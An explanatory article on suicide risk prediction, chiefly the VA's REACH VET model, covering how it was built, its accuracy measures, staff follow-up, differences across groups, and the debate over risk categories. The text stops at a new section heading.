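# What an AI system should do with a high-stakes risk prediction about an individual: the case of suicide risk

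## How a suicide risk prediction is made and passed on

A suicide risk prediction model is a computer program that estimates how likely a particular person is to attempt or die by suicide within a set period. The estimate is called the risk score and the period is called the prediction window, so a score of 0.002 with a 30-day window means two chances in a thousand over the next 30 days. Health systems calculate these scores from data they already hold, mainly diagnoses, prescriptions and visits, and use the scores to decide whom to contact. The score affects the person only through the response, meaning whatever staff do because of it, which can be anything from a phone call to involuntary hospitalization.

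The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system, has used such a model nationally since February 2017. The programme is called REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment). Each month, VA scores its patients and sends each medical facility the names of the 0.1% of its patients with the highest scores. A clinician then reviews each listed patient's care and contacts the patient. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Veteran Suicide* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

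### Why VA wanted more than screening questions

In 2019, 31.6 of every 100,000 veterans died by suicide, compared with 16.8 of every 100,000 other adults, according to the VA data in GAO's audit. When VA began work on a model in 2013, it already had suicide prevention coordinators and the Veterans Crisis Line, which veterans and their families can now reach at any hour by dialling 988 and pressing 1. Clinicians could also put a warning in the electronic record of a patient they judged to be at high risk. VA calls this warning a "high-risk flag", but "chart warning" is the safer term because the warning is based on a clinician's judgment and not on the model.

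All of this depended on somebody noticing the risk, and often nobody did. *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, by the VA researcher John McCarthy, cites an analysis of the Patient Health Questionnaire, a nine-item depression form whose last item asks about suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks. Patients who reported such thoughts had a higher risk of suicide, but 72% of the suicides were among patients who had screened negative on that item.

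The question can be useful despite the 72%. Some people keep suicidal thoughts to themselves, and some are not having them on the day they fill in the form, but much of the 72% comes from the relative sizes of the groups. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, a paper on civilian health systems, gives a comparable figure: the 6% of patients who reported suicidal thoughts on more than half of days accounted for 35% of suicide attempts and deaths. Their rate was roughly eight times everyone else's, but 65% of the attempts and deaths still occurred among the other patients because there were so many more of them. A model that flags a small number of people can likewise miss most attempts and deaths, even if the people it flags are at much higher risk.

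VA kept using the questions and began asking more people. In 2018 it adopted Risk ID, a standard screening procedure for all its patients. At least once a year, a staff member asks each veteran the questions in the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a short set about suicidal thoughts, plans, intent and recent behaviour. If a veteran screens positive, a clinician does a longer evaluation to judge both immediate and long-term risk.

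VA's Lisa Brenner presented early results at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Identifying and Managing Veteran Suicide Risk* (2023). In 2018–2019, when screening still began with the depression questionnaire, VA screened about 4.1 million veterans in outpatient care. Of these, 3.5% screened positive on the questionnaire, and 0.4% also screened positive on the Columbia questions. Among about a million veterans in emergency departments and urgent care centres, 2.1% screened positive on both. HMP Global Learning Network's *VA Reports Record Levels of Veteran Suicide Risk Screening and Follow-Up Evaluations* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, 88% of veterans who had received VA care in the past year had completed the annual screen, and 96% of those found to be at risk had a full evaluation within 24 hours.

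Even at 88%, screening depends on a veteran coming in and answering the question candidly. A model is attractive because it needs only a record, but VA can't score people it has never treated. GAO notes that about three in five veterans who died by suicide in 2019 had received no VA health care in that year or the year before. KTVU's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026) reports that VA's newest annual figures show the suicide rate falling among veterans enrolled in its health care and rising among those who are not.

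### Building the model

Scientists from VA and the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) published a proof of concept in 2015, with McCarthy as lead author. NIMH's *Study May Help Department of Veterans Affairs Find Patients with High Risk* describes the design. The team took VA's patients from fiscal years 2009 to 2011, used the National Death Index to identify those who had died by suicide, and randomly split the population into two halves. Each half contained 3,180 suicides and 1,056,004 controls. The team fitted the model on one half and tested it on the other to guard against a model that only reproduces the quirks of the data it was fitted on.

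McCarthy's slides fill in the rest. The unit was the patient-month: the team included everyone who died by suicide in a given month and a 1% sample of the patients who survived it. For each it had 381 variables from the health record, covering demographics, known risk factors and the timing of particular events, and it combined them by logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₈₁x₃₈₁

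Here p is the probability that the patient dies by suicide in that month. Each x is an item from the record (for example, 1 if the patient went to an emergency department last month and 0 if not), and each b is a weight. The fitting procedure sets the weights so that the predictions match the actual deaths as closely as possible.

The sample includes every death but only one in a hundred survivors, so suicide is about a hundred times more common in it than in reality. In logistic regression, this distorts the intercept, b₀, but barely changes the other weights. The model therefore still ranks patients correctly even if nobody corrects the probabilities, and the ranking is what mattered for VA's purpose.

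The team sorted patients by score and looked at the top 0.1%. Their suicide rate was 30 times the rate in the validation sample as a whole, GAO reports, and only 21% of them (1,253 of 5,969) had a chart warning. They also had a very high death rate from other causes over the next 12 months, according to NIMH, so high scores were not specific to suicide.

A model with 381 variables was awkward to run every month on millions of records, so VA brought in Ronald Kessler of Harvard Medical School, whose team cut the list to 61 in a 2017 paper. McCarthy describes two steps. The first used forward stepwise regression and ten-fold cross-validation to decide how many variables to keep. Forward stepwise regression starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit. Ten-fold cross-validation splits the data into ten parts and tests each size of model on every part in turn,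 after fitting it on the other nine.

The second step used an elastic net to choose which variables to keep. This is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. If a variable contributes little, the penalty shrinks its weight to zero, which removes it from the model. The method also handles heavily overlapping variables fairly well, such as mental health treatment in the past 12 months and in the past 24.

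GAO describes the predictive power of the 61-variable model as comparable to or slightly higher than that of the original, which used more variables. Kessler explained why in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*. As variables are added, accuracy rises, levels off, and then starts to fall. It falls because the extra variables fit noise.

GAO lists all 61 variables. Many are unsurprising, such as a suicide attempt in the past month, 6 months or 18 months; a recent discharge from a psychiatric ward; depression, bipolar I disorder or a substance use disorder; homelessness; and visits to an emergency department. The list also includes age, sex, race, marital status and region, prescriptions for antidepressants, opioids and sedatives, and the degree of disability that VA attributes to military service. More surprising variables include arthritis,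 lupus, diabetes, a prescription for statins (cholesterol drugs), and the number of days on which the patient used outpatient care in the eighth month before the scoring date.

The model's 61 variables should not be read as causes of suicide. The selection procedure looked for the smallest set of variables that together ranked patients well, and a variable can be included because it is a proxy for something else. According to GAO, VA has warned that a condition missing from the list, such as bipolar II disorder, may still predict suicide. None of the 61 is an answer to a screening question or a phrase from a clinician's notes, which is one reason the model and Risk ID can identify different people.

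### From scores to a list of names

David Shulkin, who ran VA's health service from 2015 to 2017 and then the whole department, told Government Executive that VA had always been "sort of being reactive" about suicide. He asked staff to put the model into practice as soon as possible. Pilot work began in late 2016, and by February 2017 every facility was receiving a monthly list. VA introduced the model through policy memos, a coordinator at every medical centre, web-based training and a web dashboard, according to VA's Aaron Eagan in *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference* (2017). VA replaced the 61-variable model with a revised one, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025.

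Each month, the program scores everyone who has had inpatient or outpatient care from VA in the previous two years and picks out the top 0.1% at each of 141 facilities, according to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021). In its first two years, it identified between 6,300 and 6,700 people a month nationally. At the seven facilities GAO looked at, the lists for June 2021 had between 16 and 46 names.

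The cut-off is therefore a rank within a facility, not a level of risk. This makes the workload predictable, since a hospital with 30,000 patients will always get about 30 names. It also means that the same score could put a veteran on the list at one hospital but not at another.

### The measures, with an invented example

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients and a model that predicts suicide attempts over the next 12 months. The clinic decides to act on the 100 patients with the highest scores. The cut-off score is called the threshold, and the system marks each of the 100 patients with a flag. A year later, the clinic finds that 20 of its patients attempted suicide, 4 of whom had flags.

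The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome within the window, here 4 out of 100, or 4%. The other 96 are false positives. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the system had flagged, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. Risk concentration is the outcome rate among flagged people divided by the rate in the whole population, here 4% divided by 0.2%, or 20.

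These numbers all describe the same four people, and anyone who hears only one of them will get the wrong idea. The people this model flags have twenty times the average risk, but the model is also wrong about 96 of every 100 people it flags, if each one who does not attempt suicide counts as an error, and it misses four attempts in five.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. If the 100 flagged patients had an average score of 4%, the model was well calibrated for that group. If their average score was 12%, the model overstated their risk threefold, even though it would have flagged the same people, with the same PPV and sensitivity. Poor calibration is tolerable in a programme that only ranks patients, but it would mislead a clinician who reads "12%" on a screen.

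"False positive" is an unfortunate term for a patient because it suggests that the patient was well or that the flag was a mistake, and neither follows. As a group, the 100 flagged patients had a risk far above the clinic's average, and nobody could have known beforehand which four would make an attempt. Some of the other 96 may have been counted as false positives because somebody called them in time to prevent an attempt.

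All these figures depend on the time window, which people often omit when quoting them. VA's *REACH VET* (2018), a programme overview, puts the risk concentration for suicide in the top 0.1% at 33 over one month and 15 over one year. The patients are the same in both figures, but very high risk tends to subside, so the flagged group becomes more like everyone else as follow-up lengthens. PPV rises with a longer window because there is more time for the outcome to occur.

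*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* reports on a separate VA model, using data from 391,018 short psychiatric admissions. With the threshold set to flag the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, sensitivity was between 22.4% and 32.2%, depending on the time window, and PPV over 12 months was 1.2%. These patients had just left a psychiatric ward, and the suicide rate after discharge is very high. REACH VET scores everyone in VA care, and its PPV for death by suicide is far lower, at 0.05% according to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*.

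Even people who know the field use these words loosely. NIMH's release on the 2015 model called it more sensitive than clinicians' own warnings because clinicians had identified fewer than a third of the patients with the highest scores. This limited overlap shows that the model and the clinicians were picking different people, but comparing their sensitivity requires counting how many of the people who later died had been on each list.

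### From the dashboard to the phone call

The names go onto a dashboard on an internal VA website. Each facility's director has to appoint a REACH VET coordinator, who checks the dashboard and finds a suitable clinician for each new name. This is the veteran's mental health clinician if the veteran is already in treatment, and otherwise the primary care clinician or mental health staff. The coordinator tells the clinician about the flag and records the notification in the veteran's chart. According to GAO, VA's guidance allows a week for these steps and another week for everything the clinician then has to do.

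The clinician first reviews the veteran's record. According to VA's overview, the review should cover all of the veteran's care, not just the part that the reviewer provides. The clinician checks whether the diagnoses and treatment plan are up to date and whether the veteran can get the services that he or she needs or has asked for. GAO adds a check for missed appointments that nobody followed up. The clinician then considers what to add to the veteran's care. One option is a safety plan, a short document written with the veteran that lists warning signs, coping steps and people to contact in a crisis. Others are regular caring messages, closer attention to stressful events in the veteran's life, and help with ways of coping.

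The clinician then reaches out to the veteran, explains why, asks about current symptoms and stresses, and discusses any changes to care. A note in the chart, on a standard template, completes the task.

The model's flag requires staff only to review the veteran's record and make contact, and it does not dictate a treatment. If the contact reveals an immediate danger, the clinician's own evaluation triggers stronger measures. VA requires much more once a clinician has judged a veteran to be at high risk and placed a warning in the chart. The facility must then offer at least four mental health visits within 30 days, complete a safety plan within 7 days, and review the warning after 80 to 100 days. GAO found that the model flagged 98,814 veterans between February 2017 and June 2021, and that only 5,438 of them (6%) later received a chart warning.

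An official at one facility told GAO that the model had flagged veterans with a new cancer diagnosis because they were spending so much time in hospital. These veterans were getting medical treatment but had no contact with mental health staff, and the official thought REACH VET could help them the most.

### How much of it gets done

VA tracks each step through the notes that coordinators and clinicians write. McCarthy gives the figures for three dates. Except in the last row, they are shares of everyone on that month's list.

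| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician re-evaluated care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Clinician attempted outreach | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Share of outreach attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |

In McCarthy and colleagues' evaluation, the early procedure broke down mainly when coordinators passed cases to clinicians. In March 2017 there were 6,334 people on the list. Coordinators acknowledged 5,484 of them, but clinicians acknowledged only 3,200. Clinicians followed through on most of the cases they acknowledged, re-evaluating the care of 2,923 people and trying to reach 2,736.

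Clinicians did not reach everyone they tried to contact. They got through to 2,024 people in March 2017, or 32% of the list, and to 4,020 of 6,624 in December 2018, or 61%. Multiplying the September 2021 percentages gives about 88%. This large improvement is more informative than the rise in attempts to 99%.

Repeat flags are another reason for caution about the 99%. GAO counted 351,234 flags for those 98,814 veterans, so 72% of flags went to somebody the model had flagged before (this is unrelated to the 72% from the depression questionnaire). More than 1,400 veterans had over 20 flags each. When a name comes up again, the clinician decides whether another call is needed, and has to write something down only if care should change. Some of the outreach in the later figures was therefore presumably a call from an earlier month. A completed template also shows only that a review took place,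 and doesn't show how good it was. None of this establishes whether veterans were better off, and the results for care and for deaths suggest different answers.

Because names repeat, the workload is lighter than the length of the lists would imply. The 98,814 people identified over 53 months at 140 facilities come to about 13 new names per facility per month. But the staff who do this work also have other jobs. Suicide prevention coordinators manage the chart warnings and take referrals from the crisis line, among other duties. GAO found that VA had 345 coordinators in April 2022, above the required minimum of 266 but below the 504 that VA's own staffing model recommended. VA officials replied that the recommendation was not binding and that other staff could take on part of the load. These numbers cover all coordinators, and GAO did not work out how much of their time REACH VET takes.

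Coordinators told Government Executive anonymously that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep trying to reach veterans who did not respond. Some said that support from supervisors varied a good deal between facilities. These accounts come from a few people, but they fit the figures for December 2018 and September 2021, when the lowest percentage in the table is the share of outreach attempts that succeeded.

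Staff at all seven facilities that GAO visited also complained that most of the veterans on their lists were people they already knew and were treating. This is consistent with GAO's finding that 76% of the veterans whom the model flagged had no chart warning beforehand, because many people see a psychiatrist every month without ever having had a chart warning. For them, the flag gives staff some new information about a patient they already see. VA's unpublished internal evaluations were closer to the staff's view, suggesting that the model may mostly identify veterans who already receive the most intensive mental health care. In 2022, VA was proposing to combine the scores with data on who was dropping out of treatment and to direct outreach to those people first.

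### Alerts during a visit, and chatbots

REACH VET analyzes patients' records when they are not present. Nobody is waiting for the result, and staff have two weeks to act on it. The person who calls the veteran has already read the chart, but the veteran has done nothing to prompt the call and may be surprised by it.

A hospital can also calculate a score during a visit and show it to the clinician as an alert. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* evaluated a model that could produce such scores, using 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients. In the group with the highest scores, staff would have had to screen 271 people to find one who went on to attempt suicide, a PPV of about 0.4%, and 23 to find one with suicidal thoughts. An alert gives the clinician minutes rather than weeks to respond, but the patient is in the room and the clinician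 can ask them directly.

A chatbot has no medical chart or clinician to rely on. It works only from what a person types, and it has to reply immediately. It usually detects signs of danger in the words themselves rather than estimating a probability over the next 30 days. Escalation, which means passing the concern to someone with more authority or ability to act, is routine in a hospital, where that person is nearby. A company that runs a chatbot may not know who the user is or what country they are in. It will also seldom learn what happened to the user, and without that information nobody can calculate a PPV.

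## Checking what a score means before acting on it

"High risk" on a dashboard can mean that a person is likely to die by suicide in the coming month, or that they belong to a group whose suicide rate is many times the average. In REACH VET it has only the second meaning, and the difference matters a great deal to whoever decides how urgently to act.

*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) reports the counts that show how large the difference is. The researchers used the original 61-variable model to recompute the scores of all living VA patients at the start of each of five months in 2018. They marked the top 0.1% of scores each month, then checked which patients had attempted or died by suicide within 30 days.

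### One month of predictions, counted out

These are the monthly averages. The ceilings and the sensitivities follow from the counts.

| | Death by suicide | Attempt or death |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored | 6,277,109 | 6,277,109 |
| Patients flagged | 6,276 | 6,276 |
| Patients with the outcome within 30 days | 179 | 2,236 |
| Of these, flagged | 3.4 | 325 |
| PPV | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Highest PPV possible with this list | 2.85% | 35.6% |
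| Sensitivity | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Rate among flagged patients, relative to all others | 19 times | 170 times |

For deaths, the PPV is 3.4 ÷ 6,276, or 0.054%, which is about one flagged person in 1,850. The sensitivity is 3.4 ÷ 179, or 1.9%. The other 176 or so deaths each month were among people the model had not flagged.

The PPV of 0.054% is so low partly because the list has 6,276 places and there are only 179 deaths to find. Even a perfect model that put all 179 people on the list would have a PPV of 179 ÷ 6,276, or 2.85%, and about 97 of every 100 people it flagged would be false positives. Whether a low PPV is good enough, and so where to set the threshold, depends on what a flag leads to.

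But the ceiling explains only part of the low PPV. The list had room for all 179 people who died, and the model found three or four of them. (Dividing the PPV by its ceiling gives the sensitivity, 1.9%, as it always does when the list has more names than there were deaths.) Still, the model found about 19 times as many of these deaths as a random draw of 6,276 names, which would have included one every five or six months.

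### Outcome, window and base rate

The PPV of the same list rises by a factor of 96 when attempts are counted as well as deaths. Most of that increase has nothing to do with the model. The combined outcome is 12.5 times as common as death alone, which multiplies the PPV by 12.5 even if sensitivity stays the same. The remaining factor of 7.6 comes from higher sensitivity, since the list contained 14.5% of the people with the combined outcome but only 1.9% of those who died.

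That second factor is surprising, because VA fitted the model to deaths, not attempts. One possible explanation is that the study counted deaths and attempts differently. Harris and colleagues took deaths from cause-of-death data, which do not depend on whether the person was in touch with VA. They took attempts from diagnosis codes and VA incident reports, so an attempt counted only if someone at VA had recorded it. McCarthy notes that site reports identify only about one in three suicides among veterans in VA care. These reports presumably miss many attempts too. Flagged patients see VA staff often, so staff are more likely to hear about their attempts. Some of the 14.5% may therefore reflect better recording rather than better prediction.

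A clinician needs to know which outcome a score predicts, because that affects how alarmed they should be. Roughly one in 19 flagged people had a recorded attempt or died within the month, and one in 1,850 died.

The prediction window causes just as much confusion, even among specialists. Harris and colleagues describe the model as predicting death within 30 days, while Dimambro, Levy and colleagues, who also work at VA, describe it in *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (2026) as predicting suicide over the next 12 months. The units can also mislead. For the top 0.1%, the 2015 proof of concept reported a suicide rate of 1,079 per 100,000 life-years, a life-year being one person followed for one year. Reading this as the risk over the next month overstates that risk twelvefold. The reported rate isn't quite the risk over the next year either, because it assumes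 the first month's rate continues for all twelve, and very high risk tends to subside.

The figure "170 times the risk" is accurate but nearly useless without a base rate. Among patients who were not flagged, about 30 in 100,000 had a recorded attempt or died by suicide in a month. The rate among flagged patients was 170 times that, or 5.2%, so about 95 of every 100 had neither outcome. This ratio compares flagged patients with everyone else, while risk concentration compares them with the whole population and is 145. For deaths, the two measures are almost equal, at 19.3 and 19.0 respectively, because so few of the deaths were among flagged patients.

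### Did the programme change its own results?

A risk concentration of 19 is well below the 30 that VA's scientists found when they validated the first model and the 33 in VA's programme overview. REACH VET was already running in 2018, so the figure may be lower because staff prevented some of the deaths that the model predicted.

This is unlikely to be the main reason. With a risk concentration of 30, about 5.4 flagged people would have died each month. To reduce that to 3.4, the programme would have had to prevent more than a third of the deaths, but VA's evaluations found no significant effect on deaths. The evaluation did find a 5% fall in the probability of a documented attempt. Without that fall, the PPV for the combined outcome would have been about 5.4% instead of 5.2%. McCarthy and colleagues point out that closer attention to flagged patients may also lead staff to record more of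 their attempts, which would raise the measured PPV.

Chance is a better explanation. There were only about 17 deaths among flagged patients in the five months, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 19 runs from 12 to 31. VA had also fitted the model to older deaths, from 2009 to 2011. And Harris and colleagues seem to have ranked all patients nationally, while the real programme ranks them within each facility, so their 6,276 patients are not exactly the ones VA staff would have called.

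The correction is therefore small for REACH VET, but it would be substantial for a programme with a very effective response. A health system that judged such a programme by its model's PPV could scrap it even though it saved lives.

### The people below the cut-off

*Characterizing Veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high-suicide-risk* (Levis, Dimambro and colleagues, 2024) looked at the deaths that the list misses. The study identified 4,810 VA patients who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018 and used each person's REACH VET score from the month before death. It classified the top 1% of scores as high risk, a group ten times as large as the one VA flags. That group still included only 452 of the people who died, or 9.4%.

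Another 44.7% had scores in the next 23% of patients, whom the team called moderate risk. The remaining 45.9% were in the bottom three quarters, the "low-risk" tier. The scores were informative, since the suicide rate was about 9.4 times the average in the top tier, 1.9 times in the middle one and 0.6 times in the lowest. But nearly half of the deaths occurred in the lowest tier because it was so large. Only 104 of the 4,810 people had a chart warning from a clinician in their last three months, fewer than were in the top tier.

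People in the lowest tier were older than those in the top tier, with a median age of 69 against 53.5, and far fewer had a diagnosis of depression (33% against 97%). They were also more often married and had spent far less time in psychiatric wards.

Veterans in the lowest tier also had emptier records. The team's measure of mental health burden was missing for 32% of them, compared with 6% of the highest tier. A veteran who sees a private doctor, or who never tells VA staff about his or her troubles, can have as few problems on record as someone who is well, and a model that works from records is unlikely to distinguish the two.

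Dimambro and colleagues analyzed the text of clinicians' notes. They matched each person who died with up to five living patients from the same facility who had the same REACH VET percentile. Because the scores within each set were equal, any success at distinguishing those who died from those who lived was an improvement on REACH VET. The text helped most with low- and moderate-risk patients, where REACH VET's list does worst. However, the team used notes written between 5 and 30 days before each death, and the text could not help with the 38% of people who died who had no notes from that period.

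Petiprin's *Insights into factors contributing to suicide risk among veterans* summarizes a study led by McCarthy, which found that methods of suicide differ between veterans with high and low predicted risk. The findings support offering safety counselling to all veterans, whatever their scores.

### One model, different groups

A model can work much better or worse for a particular group than its average performance suggests. Harris and colleagues studied legal-involved veterans, VA's term for those who had been in contact with its programmes for people in jail, in prison or before the courts. These veterans were 0.8% of patients but 11.8% of those the model flagged, even though the model has no variable for legal involvement. It presumably flagged them because of factors that often accompany legal involvement, such as homelessness and substance use.

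| Attempt or death within 30 days | All patients | Legal-involved veterans |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Sensitivity | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Rate among flagged patients, relative to others in the same group | 170 times | 26 times |

The model did better for legal-involved veterans by the first two measures and far worse by the third. The third is misleading because legal-involved veterans who were not flagged also had a high rate of attempts, which made the flagged ones stand out less. For deaths alone the PPV was 0.10%, but that figure is based on a handful of deaths, and the true value could easily be several times higher or lower.

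Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, used data from 2021 to test whether a model built for legal-involved veterans would do better. They first refitted the model's weights on all VA patients, with attempts and deaths combined as the outcome. Among legal-involved veterans, that model had a PPV of 11.7% and a sensitivity of 44.9%. When they refitted it on legal-involved veterans alone, the figures rose to 12.4% and 47.3%. They then added four predictors that clinicians had suggested: family discord, severe pain, a positive result on the Columbia screening questions, and a past attempt that caused injury. With these added, the figures fell slightly to 12.1% and 46.4%.

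None of these differences was statistically significant, so the paper's statement that retraining "improves the model's predictive ability" for this group is too strong. The larger difference, between 6.8% for the original model and 11.7% for the model refitted on everyone, suggests that the choice of outcome matters more than having a separate model for this group. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different years and defined legal involvement differently, and because Meerwijk and colleagues tested each model on the data they had fitted it to, which makes it look better than it is. They also argue for the combined outcome on ethical grounds, since an attempt does lasting harm even when the person survives. But their models correctly flagged fewer than ten deaths a month among legal-involved veterans.

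#### Race and ethnicity

Among the veterans in the study by Levis and colleagues, 10.1% of the White patients who died had scored in the top 1%, compared with 7.2% (8 people) of the Native American or Pacific Islander patients and 5.9% (15 people) of the Black patients. The team concluded that the model underestimates the risk of some groups.

In matched data from Dimambro and colleagues, Black patients made up 5.4% of the people who died by suicide but 11.7% of the living patients with the same REACH VET percentiles. Black patients' odds of dying by suicide were therefore less than half those of other patients with the same score, so the model overstated their risk relative to everyone else's.

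Both findings can be true. If most people in a group have low scores, few will reach the threshold, even when the scores are somewhat too high. Even a perfectly calibrated model with a single threshold will usually flag a smaller share of the people who die by suicide in a group with a lower suicide rate. The evidence here supports the claim that the model misses a larger share of the Black veterans who die by suicide, but not the claim that it scores Black veterans too low. This distinction affects the remedy. Raising the scores of everyone in the group would flag more of the people who will die by suicide, but also many more who would never have made an attempt.

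#### Women

In March 2024 the nonprofit Disabled American Veterans warned that REACH VET used retired male servicemembers as its baseline (Government Executive, 2024). It also objected that the model left out military sexual trauma, VA's term for sexual assault or harassment during service. One in three female veterans and one in 50 male veterans have told a VA clinician that they experienced it.

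Two months later, Glantz (2024) reported in *Veteran Suicide Prevention Algorithm Favors White Men* that the model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women, and that it did not account for intimate partner violence. These omissions were worse because the suicide rate among women veterans had risen by 24% between 2020 and 2021, nearly four times the rise among men, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Paulette Yazzie, an Air Force veteran, called it "offensive" that VA could rationalize overlooking women at risk.

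The two complaints here are not equally well supported. The first is that the model scored women too low. A weight on "divorced and male" does not by itself show this, because a model that ranks everyone by the probability of death will mostly flag men as long as men die by suicide at a higher rate.

The counts from 2017 and 2018 don't support the complaint either, since neither set shows that women's scores are too low. In the data from Levis and colleagues, 12.8% of the women who died had been in the top 1% of scores, compared with 9.3% of the men. In the data from Dimambro and colleagues, women were 4.2% of the people who died and 7.7% of the living patients matched to them by percentile, so a woman had about half the odds of dying of a man in the same percentile. Neither team set out to test the model on women, though, and only 23 of the women who died were in the top 1%. Each percentile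 also covers a broad range of scores, so the men may have had higher scores than the women they were compared with.

The second complaint, about the missing variables, is harder to answer. RAND's *Suicide Among Veterans* reports elevated suicide rates among VA patients who screened positive for military sexual trauma. A model can give women as a group high enough scores and still be poor at identifying which women are in most danger, and leaving out a predictor would make it worse at this. Other variables may have partly compensated for the omission. Of the 160 people in the study by Levis and colleagues who had died and had a record of such trauma, 22 (13.8%) were in the top 1%, a larger share than among the rest. To settle the matter, VA would have to measure the model's accuracy among women alone, with and without the two variables.

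### REACH VET 2.0

VA put both variables into the revised model that it has used since June 2025. It also took race and ethnicity out. Evan Carey, the acting director of VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, told lawmakers that the aim was to keep up the model's performance in finding veterans "at the highest risk quartiles", Government Executive (2025) reported. (A quartile is a quarter of all patients. The programme flags one in a thousand.)

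Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide* summarizes the 2026 *BMJ Mental Health* study behind the new model. The developers used 2016 to 2019 data on more than 7 million veterans, with 650 clinical, demographic and area-level predictors whose values can change over time. Area-level predictors describe the place where a veteran lives, not the veteran. The developers used ensemble methods instead of a single logistic regression. These methods combine the predictions of several models so that their errors partly offset one another.

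The summary describes the new model as having better case identification, greater risk concentration and "equitable performance across demographic groups", but gives no figures for these. If version 2.0 doubled the old risk concentration for deaths, from 19 to 38, then with the 2018 list size and number of deaths it would flag about 7 of the 179 people who died each month instead of 3 or 4. The PPV would rise to about 0.11% and the sensitivity to 3.8%. That would be a real advance in prediction, but the list would still miss 96% of the deaths. Unless VA shortens the list or lengthens the window, the PPV for deaths can't exceed 2.85%, even if the list includes everyone who dies.

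"Equitable performance" also needs a definition. It could mean equal sensitivity, equal PPV or equal calibration, and the figures on Black veterans show that these measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Removing race from the model does not settle which definition to use. The new model must give the same score to two veterans whose records differ only in race, even if their groups have different suicide rates. This may bring more Black veterans onto the list, which would address the concern raised by Levis and colleagues. It may also widen the difference between groups in the suicide rate that a given score corresponds to.

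REACH VET began in 2017, so for most of the period covered by the new data, 2016 to 2019, staff were already calling the people with the highest scores. If those calls prevented any deaths, the new model will underestimate the risk such people would face without them. The evaluations suggest that the calls had little effect on deaths, so this error is probably small, but it will be larger in models trained on later data if the programme becomes better at preventing deaths.

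### Whether a risk category should decide who gets care

NICE's *Self-harm* (2024), a guideline from England's health care standards body, tells staff not to predict suicide or repeated self-harm using risk tools or categories of low, medium and high risk. Staff should not use these to decide who gets treatment or who goes home, either. The guideline says they should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe. Mental health professionals should also write a "risk formulation", an account of how the person's difficulties and strengths fit together, which informs the care plan.

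NICE wrote this guidance for people who have self-harmed. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, issued in 2025, extends it to every mental health practitioner in England. It argues that suicidal impulses can shift within minutes, so a risk category may be wrong within hours of being assigned. It also describes a "low-risk paradox". Of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had assessed four of those five as at low or no risk when they last saw them.

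The paradox is weaker evidence against prediction than it looks, because a large enough low-risk group will contain most of the deaths even if the rating is informative. But it is very strong evidence against turning away people rated low-risk. If VA had offered care only to the people on its 2018 lists, it would have excluded 176 of the 179 people who died each month.

NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) records that the committee worried most about services withholding treatment from people who were not "high" risk, which members had seen happen. They also feared that a category would make risk look fixed, so that staff would overlook new dangers. The review's question explicitly included machine learning, but the reviewers found no study that compared using a risk tool with not using one. They relied instead on two studies that compared different kinds of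 staff, and the committee based most of its recommendations on its own experience. It also decided against calling for more research because it thought new evidence would be unlikely to affect practice.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object to nearly every step of this. They argue that NICE ignored a large literature on how well models predict, and that NHS England then extended the result to a wider population without a new review. They accept that denial of care is a serious concern, but clinicians can deny care without a model, and nobody has measured whether models make it more common. Fazel has a stake in the answer because he helped to develop a set of risk tools, as the article declares. He and Seyedsalehi want researchers to test how models affect patients before clinicians use them, and they think good models could supplement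 clinical decisions.

REACH VET is an example of that supplementary role. The flag adds a review and a phone call, and veterans who aren't flagged keep all the care they already had, including the annual screening questions. Meerwijk and colleagues note that suicidal patients outside the top 0.1% still receive care under VA's ordinary clinical guideline. Used this way, a model that misses 98% of deaths does not take care away from the people it misses. This avoids the harm that the committee feared most, but it still falls outside the English guidance, which forbids using a tool to predict suicide at all.

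It avoids the harm only if two conditions hold. First, staff must not treat the absence of a flag as reassurance, which is tempting when a computer has checked six million records and not flagged their patient. Second, the time for the extra calls must not come from the care of unflagged patients. If a coordinator with a full caseload reviews a flagged veteran's chart instead of calling back an unflagged one who has asked for help, the flag is affecting who gets care, even if the policy doesn't intend it to.

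## Choosing a response, and what it does to people flagged in error

In the 2018 data on REACH VET, about 95 of every 100 flagged patients neither died by suicide nor had a recorded attempt in the following month, so staff spend most of their effort on these patients. A response that helps the other five can still be a bad choice if it harms the 95.

"Flagged in error" can mean two different things. A veteran who never attempts suicide may still have been very unwell when the model flagged them, and may be glad somebody called. But when a student's history essay sets off an alert on their school laptop, the software has misread the text and there is nothing to respond to.

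### Chart reviews, messages and phone calls

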